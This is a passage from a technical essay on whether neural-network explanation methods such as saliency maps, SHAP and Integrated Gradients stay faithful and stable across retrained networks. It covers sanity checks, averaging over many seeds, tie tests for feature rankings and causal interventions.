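### Features that good models rank alike

The theorem doesn't apply to a pair of features that all good models put in the same order, and correlation alone doesn't make two good models disagree. Suppose the correct weights of the two measurements differ by $g$. A model has to make the weights equal before it can reverse their order, and this adds an average squared error of

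$$\frac{g^2(1-\rho)}{2}.$$

With correct weights of 1.5 and 0.5, the added error is only about 0.1% of the variance of $y$ at a correlation of 0.99, but nearly 8% at a correlation of 0.5. Reversals therefore add little error when two features are highly correlated and similarly important, and much more when either condition fails.

The preprint's experiments show the same pattern. In the tumour data, the largest perimeter and largest area of the nuclei had a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance changed 48% of the time among XGBoost models. The average area and a measure of how often the outline curves inwards had a correlation of 0.82, and their order changed only 2% of the time. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, borrowers' age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and the order never changed.

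The theorem also applies if any networks disagree, however few. If 999 networks out of 1,000 rely more on the tumour's edge than on its centre and one relies more on the centre, no complete and stable ranking is faithful to all of them. The pathologist would still be right that the laboratory's procedure nearly always produces networks that rely more on the edge.

The preprint's experiment with a small language model, DistilBERT, suggests that training may reach only a limited part of the Rashomon set. The researchers fine-tuned the model with five seeds to judge film reviews and compared the attention each word received. For 14.5% of pairs of neighbouring words, the order by attention changed more than 10% of the time. When the researchers instead made ten versions by adding random noise to the attention weights, 88% of pairs changed order that often. They treat the noisy versions as representing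 the full Rashomon set, which assumes that these versions work equally well.

### From two weights to pixels and deep networks

Because the proof makes no assumptions about the model, it covers saliency maps too. If one pixel matters more than another in one network but less in a second, no complete ranking of the pixels is faithful to both networks. But people rarely care which of two neighbouring pixels ranks higher. In the linear example, the weights of every accurate model add up to about 2, even though the individual weights vary. If networks differ mainly in how importance is divided among neighbouring pixels, the total for a region can be stable even when the scores of its pixels aren't. This may be another reason why coarse maps do better.

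Adding up importance scores within a region doesn't help if the features that carry the same information are far apart. If the tumour's edge and its centre both predict the response, one network may rely on the edge and another on the centre, so their explanations highlight different regions. The two regions needn't look alike to carry the same information. For example, the edge might be dark whenever the centre contains many small holes.

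It is less clear how much of the instability in deep networks comes from correlated inputs. In the linear example, the gradient is the same for every slide and the error has one minimum, but neither is true of a deep network. The preprint conjectures that a version of its argument about correlated features might hold for extremely wide networks, whose training behaves more like that of a linear model.

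Woerl and colleagues' experiments on pictures of clothing suggest that correlation between pixels isn't the only cause. It was the same for all their networks, yet the nonlinear ones had much less stable gradients.

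## If the explanation changes after retraining, is the explanation wrong?

Suppose a bank uses a network to judge loan applications, and the network refuses an applicant. SHAP gives her short credit history as the main reason. The bank retrains the network with a different seed. The new network is just as accurate and also refuses her, but SHAP now gives the size of the loan as the main reason.

Some people would conclude that neither explanation can justify the refusal. Bogaert and colleagues make the most careful version of this argument. They consider only cases like those in their CamemBERT experiment, where the networks are about equally accurate and make the same prediction, so performance gives no reason to prefer one explanation. If training were equally likely to produce every possible explanation, picking one would be arbitrary. The applicant could fairly complain that whether the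 bank told her to build up her credit history or to borrow less depended on a random number.

Others would say the explanation should change, because retraining produces a different function and an explanation describes a function. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) makes this point with a linear model like the toy tumour models. The input gradient of such a model changes whenever its weights do. Similarly, two doctors may reach the same diagnosis, one from an X-ray and the other from a blood test. An accurate account of the first doctor's reasoning doesn't become false because the second reasoned differently.

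These arguments are compatible because one is about justifying a decision and the other is about describing a network. If the network that refused the applicant would have approved her with a longer credit history, the explanation is true and useful to her, whatever other networks do. But it doesn't show that a short credit history is a good reason to refuse a loan, since equally accurate networks give it less weight. Bogaert and colleagues claim only that one model's explanation is insufficient and that researchers need to describe how explanations vary.

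The second argument is also incomplete, because an explanation can change after retraining without being faithful. A faithful explanation should change when the function changes in a relevant way, but a method that returned random speckle would also give a new map after every training run.

### Implementation invariance and its limits

Retraining can change a network's weights without changing the function it computes. If two hidden units in a layer swap places, along with all their connections, the network has different weights but the same output for every input. Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give both versions the same explanation. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a random start could lead training to either set of weights, and that this shouldn't change the attributions.

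Input gradients satisfy this requirement because the chain rule gives the same derivative however the function is split into layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT replace derivatives with finite differences, for which the chain rule doesn't generally hold. Sundararajan and colleagues show that either method can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Bogaert and colleagues used a form of relevance propagation to explain their CamemBERT models, so some of the variation in those explanations could reflect differences in weights that don't affect the output, though nobody has measured how much.

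Retrained networks rarely give equal outputs for all inputs, even when they agree on a test set. Two networks can put every test image in the same class with quite different scores. Even if their scores on those images were identical, they might respond differently to the altered images that many attribution methods use.

Networks that are almost equivalent can also have very different attributions. Suppose one network adds up two measurements, and another does the same but with a tiny ripple:

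$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2, \qquad g(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + x_2 + 0.001\,\sin\!\big(1000\,(x_1 - x_2)\big).$$

The outputs of $f$ and $g$ never differ by more than 0.001, but at the input $(1,1)$ the gradient of $f$ is $(1,1)$ and the gradient of $g$ is $(2,0)$. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of $(0,0)$ gives the same two attributions, because the ripple has the same slope everywhere on the line from the baseline to the input. Both methods satisfy implementation invariance, yet they give $x_2$ half the credit in $f$ and none in $g$.

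Occlusion gives the two networks nearly the same scores. Setting either measurement to zero lowers the output of both networks by 1, to within 0.001. In general, if the outputs of two networks never differ by more than $\delta$, their occlusion scores can't differ by more than $2\delta$, because each score is the difference between two outputs of the same network. The same limit applies to exact Shapley values, which average such differences.

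Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, cite earlier work showing that gradients in ReLU networks statistically resemble noise. A gradient map could therefore change after retraining because of a difference between the original and retrained networks that hardly affects their output.

### Maps that survive scrambled weights

The opposite failure is an explanation that stays the same when the network changes completely. In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the saliency maps from before and after. Many of the maps looked alike and had similar pixel rankings, even though the randomized networks had lost what they had learned.

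In reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) traced the result for Integrated Gradients to two choices in the analysis, which ignored the signs of the attributions and included the black background of handwritten digits. That background makes up nearly 80% of a typical image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives black pixels a score of zero in any network, so the maps for any two networks automatically agree on most pixels.

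The correlation between the original and scrambled maps fell to zero when Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, and to about 0.4 when they ignored the signs and left out the black pixels. Two random networks would also produce a correlation of about 0.4, because Integrated Gradients multiplies each averaged gradient by the pixel's brightness, and the image is the same in both maps. Sundararajan and Taly added that they hadn't shown the methods to be trustworthy.

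*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced the short paper and took up these objections. Adebayo and colleagues reported results with and without signs, and added a test in which they shuffled the training labels. A network trained on shuffled labels can memorise them but can't learn any real connection between images and labels. If training a network on CT scans with random diagnoses leaves the explanations unchanged, they don't show how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

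Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed. In the scrambling test, their maps didn't change no matter how many layers had random weights. Integrated Gradients was harder to judge, because the outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after the signed correlation had fallen to zero. Adebayo and colleagues compared the insensitive methods to an edge detector, which outlines the objects in an image without using a network.

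Guided backpropagation would probably score very well on stability across retraining, since its maps barely changed when an untrained network replaced the trained one. Such maps are stable but uninformative, so high stability is evidence of faithfulness only if the method also responds to large changes in the network.

Later critics accepted this principle but questioned the tests. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. A trained network and a random one may both respond mainly to the digit, so similar maps could be correct for both.

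Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks where the correct map should differ between trained and untrained networks. In one, each image showed two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one. Its maps therefore depend on the weights, at least on some tasks, and calling it a mere edge detector goes too far. But because the input gradient also passed the test, they concluded that the test may be too weak to help choose between methods.

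Binder and colleagues found that bad explanations can also score well on the test. Structural similarity, a common measure of whether a map has changed, depends on how much two maps vary together from pixel to pixel. Two maps of independent random noise don't vary together, so a method that produced pure noise would get close to the best possible score.

A good map might survive partial scrambling. The network can be written as $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers and $g$ is the upper layers. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after $g$ is scrambled. In ResNet-34, which has connections that skip over layers, scrambling a layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones. This argument is less helpful for the last stage of Adebayo and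 colleagues' test, where no learned weights remain.

Binder and colleagues covered parts of the image to see which maps best predicted the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation did much better than the input gradient, even though it had done worse in the scrambling test. Neither test alone is a good basis for ranking methods.

### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Scrambled weights are an extreme case. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether maps respond to a more realistic difference between trained networks. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the first, 80% of dogs and 20% of cats had a translucent watermark, so it was a useful shortcut for telling them apart. In the second, half of each had the watermark, so it gave no information about the animal. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they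 trained networks from five random starts on each of five data splits.

The networks did learn the shortcut. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, those trained with the informative watermark scored 0.92 on similar images, but only 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark scored 0.89 on both.

The explanations hardly showed this difference. For each map, Clark and colleagues divided the average importance of the pixels in the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. Across five attribution methods, this ratio was about 1 for images without a watermark and about 2 for images with one, whichever version of the data the network was trained on. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variance in the ratio, while whether the watermark had been informative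 in training explained only 2–3%.

The maps also resembled the output of a simple edge filter. When the colour code was reversed, so that bright pixels had low numbers instead of high ones, retrained networks were about as accurate as before, but two of the methods now gave watermarks less importance than the same area without a watermark. One would expect this from methods that multiply by pixel values, since a baseline of zero now means white instead of black.

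The results don't prove that the maps were wrong. A network trained with uninformative watermarks may still need to use those pixels to make out the animal behind them, so a faithful map could highlight them. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the attributions, a choice Sundararajan and Taly had criticised. An informative watermark should push the score towards "dog", and signed maps might have revealed this. Clark and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM or occlusion.

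The study does raise a problem for measures of stability. Woerl and colleagues' signal-to-noise ratio counts everything the maps of 30 networks share as signal. If all the maps highlight the bright edges in an image, some of this signal may come from the image rather than from anything the networks learned.

### Thirty thousand small networks

Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023) studied the connection between predictions and explanations on a much larger scale in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*. They used an existing collection of 30,000 networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the optimiser or the type of initialization. They analysed these settings like treatments in a drug trial, comparing their effects on a network's prediction for an image and on the explanation of that prediction.

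Predictions and saliency maps are both lists of numbers, so subtracting one from another gives a list and not a single effect size. Karimi and colleagues used a kernel, a function $k(a,b)$ that measures how similar two such lists are. The size of the effect is

$$k(a,a) - 2k(a,b) + k(b,b),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the outcomes under two settings. With their main choice, $k(a,b) = e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$, this simplifies to $2 - 2e^{-\gamma\lVert a-b\rVert^2}$. The effect is 0 if the outcomes are identical and approaches 2 as they move apart.

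They then checked whether settings with large effects on predictions also had large effects on explanations. As an ideal case, they used a dummy explanation that repeats the prediction, so the two effects have a correlation of 1. For input gradients and Integrated Gradients, the correlation was higher among more accurate networks but remained well below 1.

A setting can affect the explanation directly or through the prediction. To separate the two, Karimi and colleagues randomly shuffled the predictions among the networks and recomputed the explanations from them. The influence that remained was roughly the direct influence, and subtracting it from the total gave roughly the influence that passed through the prediction. The gap between real explanations and the ideal case grew as networks became more accurate. For SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, the influence was mostly direct. Grad-CAM had passed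 Adebayo and colleagues' tests and is the most stable method on retrained image networks, so neither passing those tests nor being stable guarantees that an explanation is closely linked to the prediction.

Karimi and colleagues say the shuffling analysis only approximates a proper mediation analysis, which would separate direct from indirect effects. The networks were also tiny, with three layers and 4,970 parameters, while ResNet18 has about 11 million. They all shared the same random seed, so the study measures the effect of changing settings, not training randomness.

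Their conclusion that explanations reflect "something other than the prediction" also needs care, because a direct influence isn't necessarily a fault. If different settings had produced the toy tumour models with weights $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$, all of the difference between their input gradients would count as direct influence, because the models make the same prediction on every slide in the dataset. Yet those gradients describe the two models exactly. An attribution is supposed to describe how a model's function responds to changes in the input, and a single prediction contains much less information than that function.

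This may also help explain why the gap grew with accuracy. Accurate networks make similar predictions, so settings have little effect on those predictions, but Karimi and colleagues found that explanations still varied about as much as they did for less accurate networks.

### Different explanations of the same network

If a change in the explanation proved that one version was wrong, most explanations would be in doubt even if training weren't random. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) applied six attribution methods to the same fixed models. For methods that sample randomly, they used enough samples for the results to settle, or far more than earlier work recommended, so randomness in the methods probably had little to do with the disagreement they found.

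On images, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad ranked pixels with a correlation of 0.001. LIME and KernelSHAP, which score whole patches, had a correlation of 0.90. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same positions.

On tabular data, the input gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed with the gradient multiplied by the input, but methods from different pairs disagreed. A linear model shows why. For $f = 0.7x_1 + 0.3x_2$ at the input $(1,3)$, the gradient is $(0.7, 0.3)$, which puts $x_1$ first. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $(0.7, 0.9)$, which puts $x_2$ first. Both explanations are right, since a one-unit change in $x_1$ changes the output more, while $x_2$ contributes more to the total because its value is larger.

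People who use these methods often have no good way to deal with disagreements between explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had come across such disagreements in their work. In 86% of responses to a separate online study, participants either used arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do.

### How to find out why an explanation changed

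Suppose the pathologist has two networks, A and B, that give different explanation maps for the same slide. Three comparisons can show whether the maps differ because of the explainer's sampling, the explanation method, or a real difference between the networks.

She should first run the explainer several times on network A. If the resulting maps differ from each other as much as they differ from network B's, she has no evidence yet that retraining matters and needs more samples. Hwang and colleagues' separate seeds for training and explanation serve the same purpose. She can skip this step for a deterministic method such as occlusion.

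Next, she should make the same changes to the slide for both networks and compare their outputs. For example, she could cover each region in turn and record how far each network's score drops. If covering the tumour's edge lowers A's score by 0.4 and B's by 0.05, the networks use the edge differently, whatever their maps look like. She should choose the changes before looking at the maps, so that her choice doesn't favour the regions that one map highlights.

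Only then should she compare the explanations.

| Outputs respond to the changes | Explanations | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Similarly | Similar | The networks use the slide in much the same way |
| Similarly | Different | The method exaggerates a small difference |
| Differently | Different | The explanation may be right to change |
| Differently | Similar | The method misses a real difference |

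The rippled function $g$ belongs in the second row when compared with $f$. The toy tumour models belong in the third, because changing the darkness of the nuclei from 1 to 0 lowers one model's score by 0.7 and the other's by 0.3, and their gradients differ in the same way. Clark and colleagues' watermark maps look like an example of the fourth.

Even in the third row, both maps could be wrong. The pathologist can check this by testing each map on the other network too. If A's map is faithful, it should predict how A's score responds to the changes better than it predicts how B's does. If it predicts both equally well, or equally badly, she can learn little about how the networks differ by comparing their maps.

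A gradient describes the effect of very small changes to the inputs. For changes of about 0.001, $g$ does respond much more to $x_1$ than to $x_2$. The gradient is misleading only as a guide to larger changes, which are usually the ones a pathologist cares about.

Another difficulty is that neither network saw a grey square in training. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem with tests that alter the image. Binder and colleagues instead used patches from a blurred copy of the image, which stay closer to real pictures. The pathologist could also paste in tissue from elsewhere on the slide. If the two networks respond differently to grey squares but similarly to blurred patches and pasted tissue, they probably differ in how they handle grey squares, not in how they use the tumour's edge.

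## Can averaging over many trained networks give an explanation worth trusting?

A saliency map from one network contains both a pattern that most retrained networks share and random effects of that network's training run. Training more networks and averaging their maps partly cancels the random effects, because they differ between runs.

Woerl and colleagues treat this as a way to estimate the mean map, the average over all the networks that the training procedure could produce:

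$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta_0,\,r}\big[S(f_{T(\theta_0,D,r)},\,x)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(f_i, x).$$

Here $S$ is the explanation method, $x$ is the image, and $f_1,\dots,f_n$ are networks from separate training runs on the same dataset $D$. If a pixel's attribution has a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across runs, the average of $n$ maps has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt n$ at that pixel.

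### How many networks does it take?

Averaging keeps the shared pattern and divides the noise by $\sqrt n$, so it multiplies the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by $\sqrt n$. Reaching a target SNR therefore takes

$$n = \left(\frac{\text{target}}{\text{SNR of one map}}\right)^2$$

networks. A target of 3 is a sensible choice. By the formula used earlier, two laboratories that each averaged their own set of networks would then get maps with an expected similarity of 0.9.

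The table applies this to Woerl and colleagues' results for ResNet18 on Imagenette. The last column corrects for the noise that remains in their 30-map means.

| Method | SNR of one map | Networks needed for an SNR of 3 | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.386 | 61 | 78 |
| Input gradient | 0.589 | 26 | 29 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.695 | 19 | 21 |
| LIME | 0.997 | 10 | 10 |
| Grad-CAM, lower layer | 1.171 | 7 | 7 |
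| Grad-CAM, top layer | 2.363 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling the SNR of an averaged explanation takes four times as many networks. The input gradient would need 104 networks to reach an SNR of 6.

The noisiest combination in the study was SHAP on VGG19 with CIFAR-10, with an SNR of 0.252. It would need 142 networks, or about 300 after the correction. Averaging 50 networks raises its corrected SNR to only about 1.2, although Woerl and colleagues say that averaging this many lifts all their SNRs well above 1.

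A single failed training run can distort the mean attribution. The median is safer, but according to *The Attribution Impossibility*, it needs about 57% more networks for the same precision if attributions follow a bell curve.

Averaging over training runs is also different from averaging over explanation methods. In *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, Xu, Anguita and colleagues combined maps from ten methods and tested the result by masking the image patches it ranked highest. For a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, simple averaging scored 0.37, worse than the best single method's 0.34 (lower is better). The score improved to about 0.31 when they combined only explanations that fitted a statistical model of how rankings scatter around a common one. Averaging one method's maps over retrained networks at least estimates a well-defined mean, but it's less clear what an average over methods estimates,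 because different methods often measure different things.

### What the average describes

An explanation averaged over 26 networks describes what the training procedure typically produces rather than the specific network a hospital has installed. If that network relies on a scanner label and the other 25 don't, the average map will barely show the label, and an auditor who looks only at the average will miss the problem.

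The average may not describe any of the networks. Suppose half of the laboratory's networks rely on the tumour's edge and the other half on its centre. The average map highlights both regions, so the pathologist could easily conclude that the networks combine evidence from both, although each relies on only one. Training more networks would make this mistake more convincing because the map would look cleaner.

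A high SNR does not rule this out. The toy tumour models split into two opposed groups but have an SNR of 2.5, so averaging just two runs raises it above 3. The pathologist should therefore keep the individual maps and check how many of them resemble the average.

Woerl and colleagues loosely illustrate how an average can contain more than any one network uses. They adjusted an image to raise its score for a class, such as "golf ball", in 20 networks at once. The resulting images were often cleaner than those made with a single network and seemed to show more complete features of the class.

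### When the average is an exact explanation

There is one case in which the average does describe a deployed model. Suppose the hospital installs all $n$ networks and uses their average output,

$$\bar f(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f_i(x).$$

The derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives, so

$$\nabla \bar f(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla f_i(x).$$

The averaged input gradient is therefore the exact input gradient of the combined model. The same is true of Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a line, if every network uses the same baseline. It is also true of exact Shapley values if every network uses the same reference values, because Shapley values are weighted sums of differences between model outputs.

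This solves the problem with the toy tumour models. Averaging the outputs of the models with weights $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$ gives a model with weights $(0.5, 0.5)$. The average attribution, which described neither original model, describes this one exactly. With enough networks, the explanation is also stable, because another laboratory's combined model would have a similar explanation.

The attributions match only if the explanation uses the same output that the hospital averages. Networks usually compute a raw score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities. Woerl and colleagues explain the raw scores, because the gradient of a probability vanishes as the probability approaches 0 or 1.

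Suppose network A gives a patient a 50% chance of responding and relies on the tumour's edge, while network B gives her a 99% chance and relies on the centre. Assume each network's raw score has a gradient of 1 with respect to the region it relies on. With two classes, the gradient of the probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$ times that of the raw score, which is 0.25 for the edge and about 0.01 for the centre. If the hospital averages the probabilities, the combined model is about 25 times as sensitive to the edge as to the centre. Averaging the raw-score gradients would wrongly suggest that it is equally sensitive to both.

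Taking absolute values before averaging also means that the averaged explanation no longer matches the combined model. If a pixel has a gradient of 1 in one network and −1 in another, small changes to that pixel don't affect the combined model's output, but the average of the absolute values is 1.

Grad-CAM has a similar problem because it replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a cell of the map is 0.4 in one network and −0.6 in another before this step. The finished maps show 0.4 and 0, which average to 0.2. But if we treat the two networks as one large network, the cell's value is −0.1, so the map shows 0. Averaging before replacing negative values with zero avoids this error. Rescaling each map to the same brightness before averaging distorts the result for any method, because it changes how much each network contributes.

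LIME can break the match because it usually keeps only a few patches of the image. Suppose it may keep only one, and three patches have these effects on two networks:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Network B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Combined model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

LIME picks patch 1 for network A and patch 3 for network B, so the average of the two explanations gives patch 2 no credit. But LIME picks patch 2 for the combined model. LIME also draws random altered copies of the image, so even if it did not select patches, the average explanation would exactly match the combined model's explanation only if every network were run on the same copies.

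### Leaving some features unranked

Averaging can't settle the order of two features that matter equally on average. Adding networks reduces the noise in the estimated difference between the features, but the true difference is zero, so which one ranks higher is still random. It may be better not to rank such features.

The strictest rule is to rank one feature above another only if every good model agrees. *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) looks for this consensus across the set of good models, called the Rashomon set. The result is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of features unordered.

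For example, suppose the pathologist adds a third measurement, the share of dead cells ($x_3$), to the darkness of the nuclei ($x_1$) and how tightly the cells are packed ($x_2$). Each measurement has a variance of 1. The first two have a correlation of 0.9, the third is unrelated to them, and the correct response score is $y = x_1 + x_2 + 3x_3$. Among all linear models whose average squared error is at most 1% of the variance of $y$, some give darkness more weight than packing and others do the opposite, but all give the share of dead cells a weight at least 1.1 higher than either. The partial ranking therefore puts the share of dead cells first and leaves the other two unordered.

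The tolerance determines how much of the ranking remains. At 6% instead of 1%, some models would rank the nuclei or the packing above the dead cells, and the ranking would be empty.

For neural networks, a researcher can check only the networks she has trained, and each new one can remove an ordering from the partial ranking but never add one. If 1% of networks reverse the order of two features, a sample of ten has a 90% chance of including none of those networks, and a sample of 100 has a 37% chance. A partial ranking from a few networks therefore contains orderings that a larger sample would remove.

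### A test for ties

*The Attribution Impossibility*, which proved that no complete ranking can suit models that disagree, proposes a less strict rule. Its method, DASH (Diversified Aggregation of SHAP), works as follows:

1. Train $M$ models with different seeds, typically 25.
2. For each model, measure each feature's importance as its average absolute SHAP value over the test data.
3. Average these importances over the models.
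4. For each pair of features, test whether the difference in importance could be due to chance, and report a tie if it could.

The test takes the difference $D_i$ between the two features' importances in each model $i$ and computes

$$Z = \frac{|\bar D|}{s_D/\sqrt M},$$

where $\bar D$ is the mean difference and $s_D$ is its standard deviation across models. A $Z$ below 1.96 counts as a tie.

In simulated data with groups of correlated features, single models reversed the order of features in the same group in 16–19% of comparisons. Averaging over 25 models reduced this to 3–4%. Resampling the SHAP values of a single model made no difference, because it doesn't reduce the variation between models. A method that ranked features only when their confidence intervals didn't overlap had even fewer reversals (0.2–3.1%), but ranked only about 55% of the pairs.

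Some pairs of features need far more models. In the breast tumour data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the nuclei changed order 45% of the time with both single models and averages of 10, and 30% of the time with averages of 25. The preprint reports no changes with averages of 50, but the experiment used a pool of only 50 models, so there was probably only one such average. By the preprint's formula, this pair needs about 120 models for a 5% error rate, and an average of 50 would give the wrong order about 14% of the time.

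The preprint also overstates what a high $Z$ means. It claims that if $Z$ is at least 1.96, no more than about 2.5% of individual models will reverse the pair. But $Z$ grows with the number of models, even if they disagree just as often. The preprint's formula for the share of models that reverse the pair is $\Phi(-Z/\sqrt M)$, where $M$ is the number of models and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With $Z = 1.96$ and 25 models, this gives 35%. To get down to 2.5% with 25 models, $Z$ would have to be 9.8.

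The test can therefore show that one feature matters more on average, but not that nearly every network relies on it more. The preprint's results for the tumour data fit this. The test flagged 47 pairs as ties, and all of them were unstable. But more than 160 pairs changed order over 10% of the time, so the test missed most of the unstable pairs. Someone who wants to know how the next network will order a pair should report the share of networks that gave each order.

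A tie doesn't prove that two features are equally important, since the test may have used too few models to detect a difference. With only five models, which the preprint suggests for a quick check, the usual threshold would also declare about 12% of equally important pairs different, instead of the intended 5%.

The preprint recommends DASH rankings as a defensible basis for the reasons that American lenders must give rejected applicants. This is hard to accept because DASH can't explain the deployed model's decision about a particular applicant. It leaves that model unchanged and averages over many people and over other models that played no part in the decision. Even if the lender deployed a combined model, DASH wouldn't give that model's exact SHAP importances, because it uses absolute values.

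### Declining to predict

Sometimes the networks disagree about the prediction itself, and explaining one network's answer then makes an arbitrary result look well founded. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) deals with this by having the networks vote and letting the combined model abstain unless a statistical test shows that the leading class is unlikely to be ahead by chance.

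With five networks, the model abstained on every input because even a unanimous vote couldn't meet the usual 5% threshold. If two classes were equally likely to get each vote, all five networks would still agree one time in 16, or 6.25%. With 20 networks that differed in their random seeds, the model abstained on only 1.4% to 16.5% of inputs, depending on the dataset.

Accuracy fell most on German Credit, the dataset with the 16.5% rate. An ordinary combined model of 20 networks was 74.7% accurate, compared with 66.4% for the selective one when abstentions counted as errors. On FashionMNIST, accuracy fell only from 92.0% to 90.2%. Ordinary combined models reduced the inconsistency between predictions but didn't eliminate it.

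Abstaining removes the cases where an explanation would have to justify an arbitrary prediction, but the remaining explanations can still disagree. Bogaert and colleagues' CamemBERT networks all classified the same passages correctly, yet the explanations for their predictions were very different.

### Averaging over images instead

Another way to get a stable result is to summarise a whole test set instead of explaining one image. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) did this with a method called OSCAR to investigate whether a classifier relies on a person's sex as a shortcut.

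OSCAR compares three networks: the classifier under audit, a network trained to predict sex from the same kind of images, and a network trained on the classifier's original task using data in which sex is roughly balanced. For each network, OSCAR divides every saliency map into regions, ranks the regions by importance, and takes each region's median rank over all the test images. It then measures the correlation between the audited classifier's ranks and the sex predictor's ranks, after removing what the balanced network's ranks explain. A high correlation suggests that the classifier relies on the same regions as the sex predictor, for reasons unrelated to its original task.

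Achara and colleagues trained classifiers on 10,000 photographs of faces in which nearly all the blond people were women and nearly all the others were men. The correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet50, and about 0.91 in a similar experiment with chest X-rays. As they made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

To check whether the correlation was stable, the researchers trained 100 networks with different seeds for each model. For ResNet50 and InceptionV3, the correlation changed with the training data but hardly at all with the seed, which is what an auditor of a training procedure would want. For two other convolutional designs, stability depended on the explanation method. They also repeated the test on a vision transformer, again comparing correlations, not maps.

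They didn't measure how much the individual maps varied, so the study doesn't show how much variation the summary removed. The networks also started from weights already trained on ImageNet, which may have made them more alike.

Averaging over images doesn't always remove training randomness. A toy tumour model with weights $(0.7, 0.3)$ favours the nuclei on every slide, so its average explanation over a thousand slides depends on the seed as much as its explanation of a single slide does. OSCAR's result is reassuring because Achara and colleagues checked it by retraining, and any other summary needs the same check.

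OSCAR also needs images that line up, so that a given region shows the same thing in each one. Faces and chest X-rays roughly do, but a tumour's edge falls in a different place on every slide. The pathologist would have to define regions by tissue type instead of position. Even then, the result would describe slides in general, not the one she is examining.

### What more networks can't fix

The most practical objection to averaging is the computation needed to train many networks, but this matters less for small networks than it may seem. Woerl and colleagues ran all their experiments on one desktop computer with a single graphics card. A laboratory has to train its 26 networks only once, and can then average their maps for any number of slides. It can also train a few networks first, estimate the SNR for its own data, and calculate how many more it needs.

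A combined model costs more to run than a single network, because every prediction requires running all the networks. A hospital that can't afford this can still use the average to study the training procedure, but it needs a separate explanation of the single network it runs.

A more serious problem is that averaging removes only what differs between runs. If every network relies on a mark left by one hospital's scanner, the mark will stand out more clearly in the average than in any single map. The average can therefore be misleading about the disease even when its $\sigma/\sqrt n$ error is tiny.

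Averaging also preserves weaknesses of the explanation method. If a variable's effect has levelled off in every network, averaging a thousand input gradients still assigns it no importance. Woerl and colleagues warn that averaging over seeds does not remove the effects of the architecture or the training settings.

Explanations also vary with the training data. In one experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility*, changing only the seed made 67 pairs of features unstable. Fixing the seed and training on different random selections of 80% of the rows made 45 unstable. An average over seeds could therefore be precise for one set of patients and still change if the laboratory had recruited others.

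Developers might train the largest models only once, and without a second run, nobody can estimate the mean explanation or how much explanations vary around it. Bogaert and colleagues showed with CamemBERT that fine-tuning one pretrained model many times is practical, but all the copies share the random effects of the same pretraining run. Developers could also train many smaller versions, but Woerl and colleagues found that stability changes with width and depth, so results from the small versions may not hold for the large one.

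There may be no evidence about what such a model's training procedure typically produces, but users can still test what this particular model does by changing its inputs or internal activity and observing the output.

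## When can an explanation support a causal claim about the network?

A trained network is unusually easy to experiment on. The pathologist can cover the tumour's edge on a slide, run the network again and compare the two scores. Apart from tiny differences in hardware arithmetic, only the covered edge differs between the runs, so it must have caused the change in score. A doctor can't check whether a drug helped a patient this way, because nobody can rerun the same month without the drug.

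Setting a variable to a chosen value from outside is an intervention, which statisticians write as do(X = x). Anyone with a copy of the network's weights can intervene on any input pixel or internal unit. Because they choose the change themselves, a hidden common cause can't explain the result.

"The network relies on the tumour's edge" is still too vague to test. A testable version has to specify four things:

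- what changes (the pixels in the band along the edge)
- what replaces it (grey, a blurred copy, or tissue from another slide)
- which inputs the claim covers (this slide, or all slides from one hospital)
- which output counts (the raw score, the probability, or the final label)

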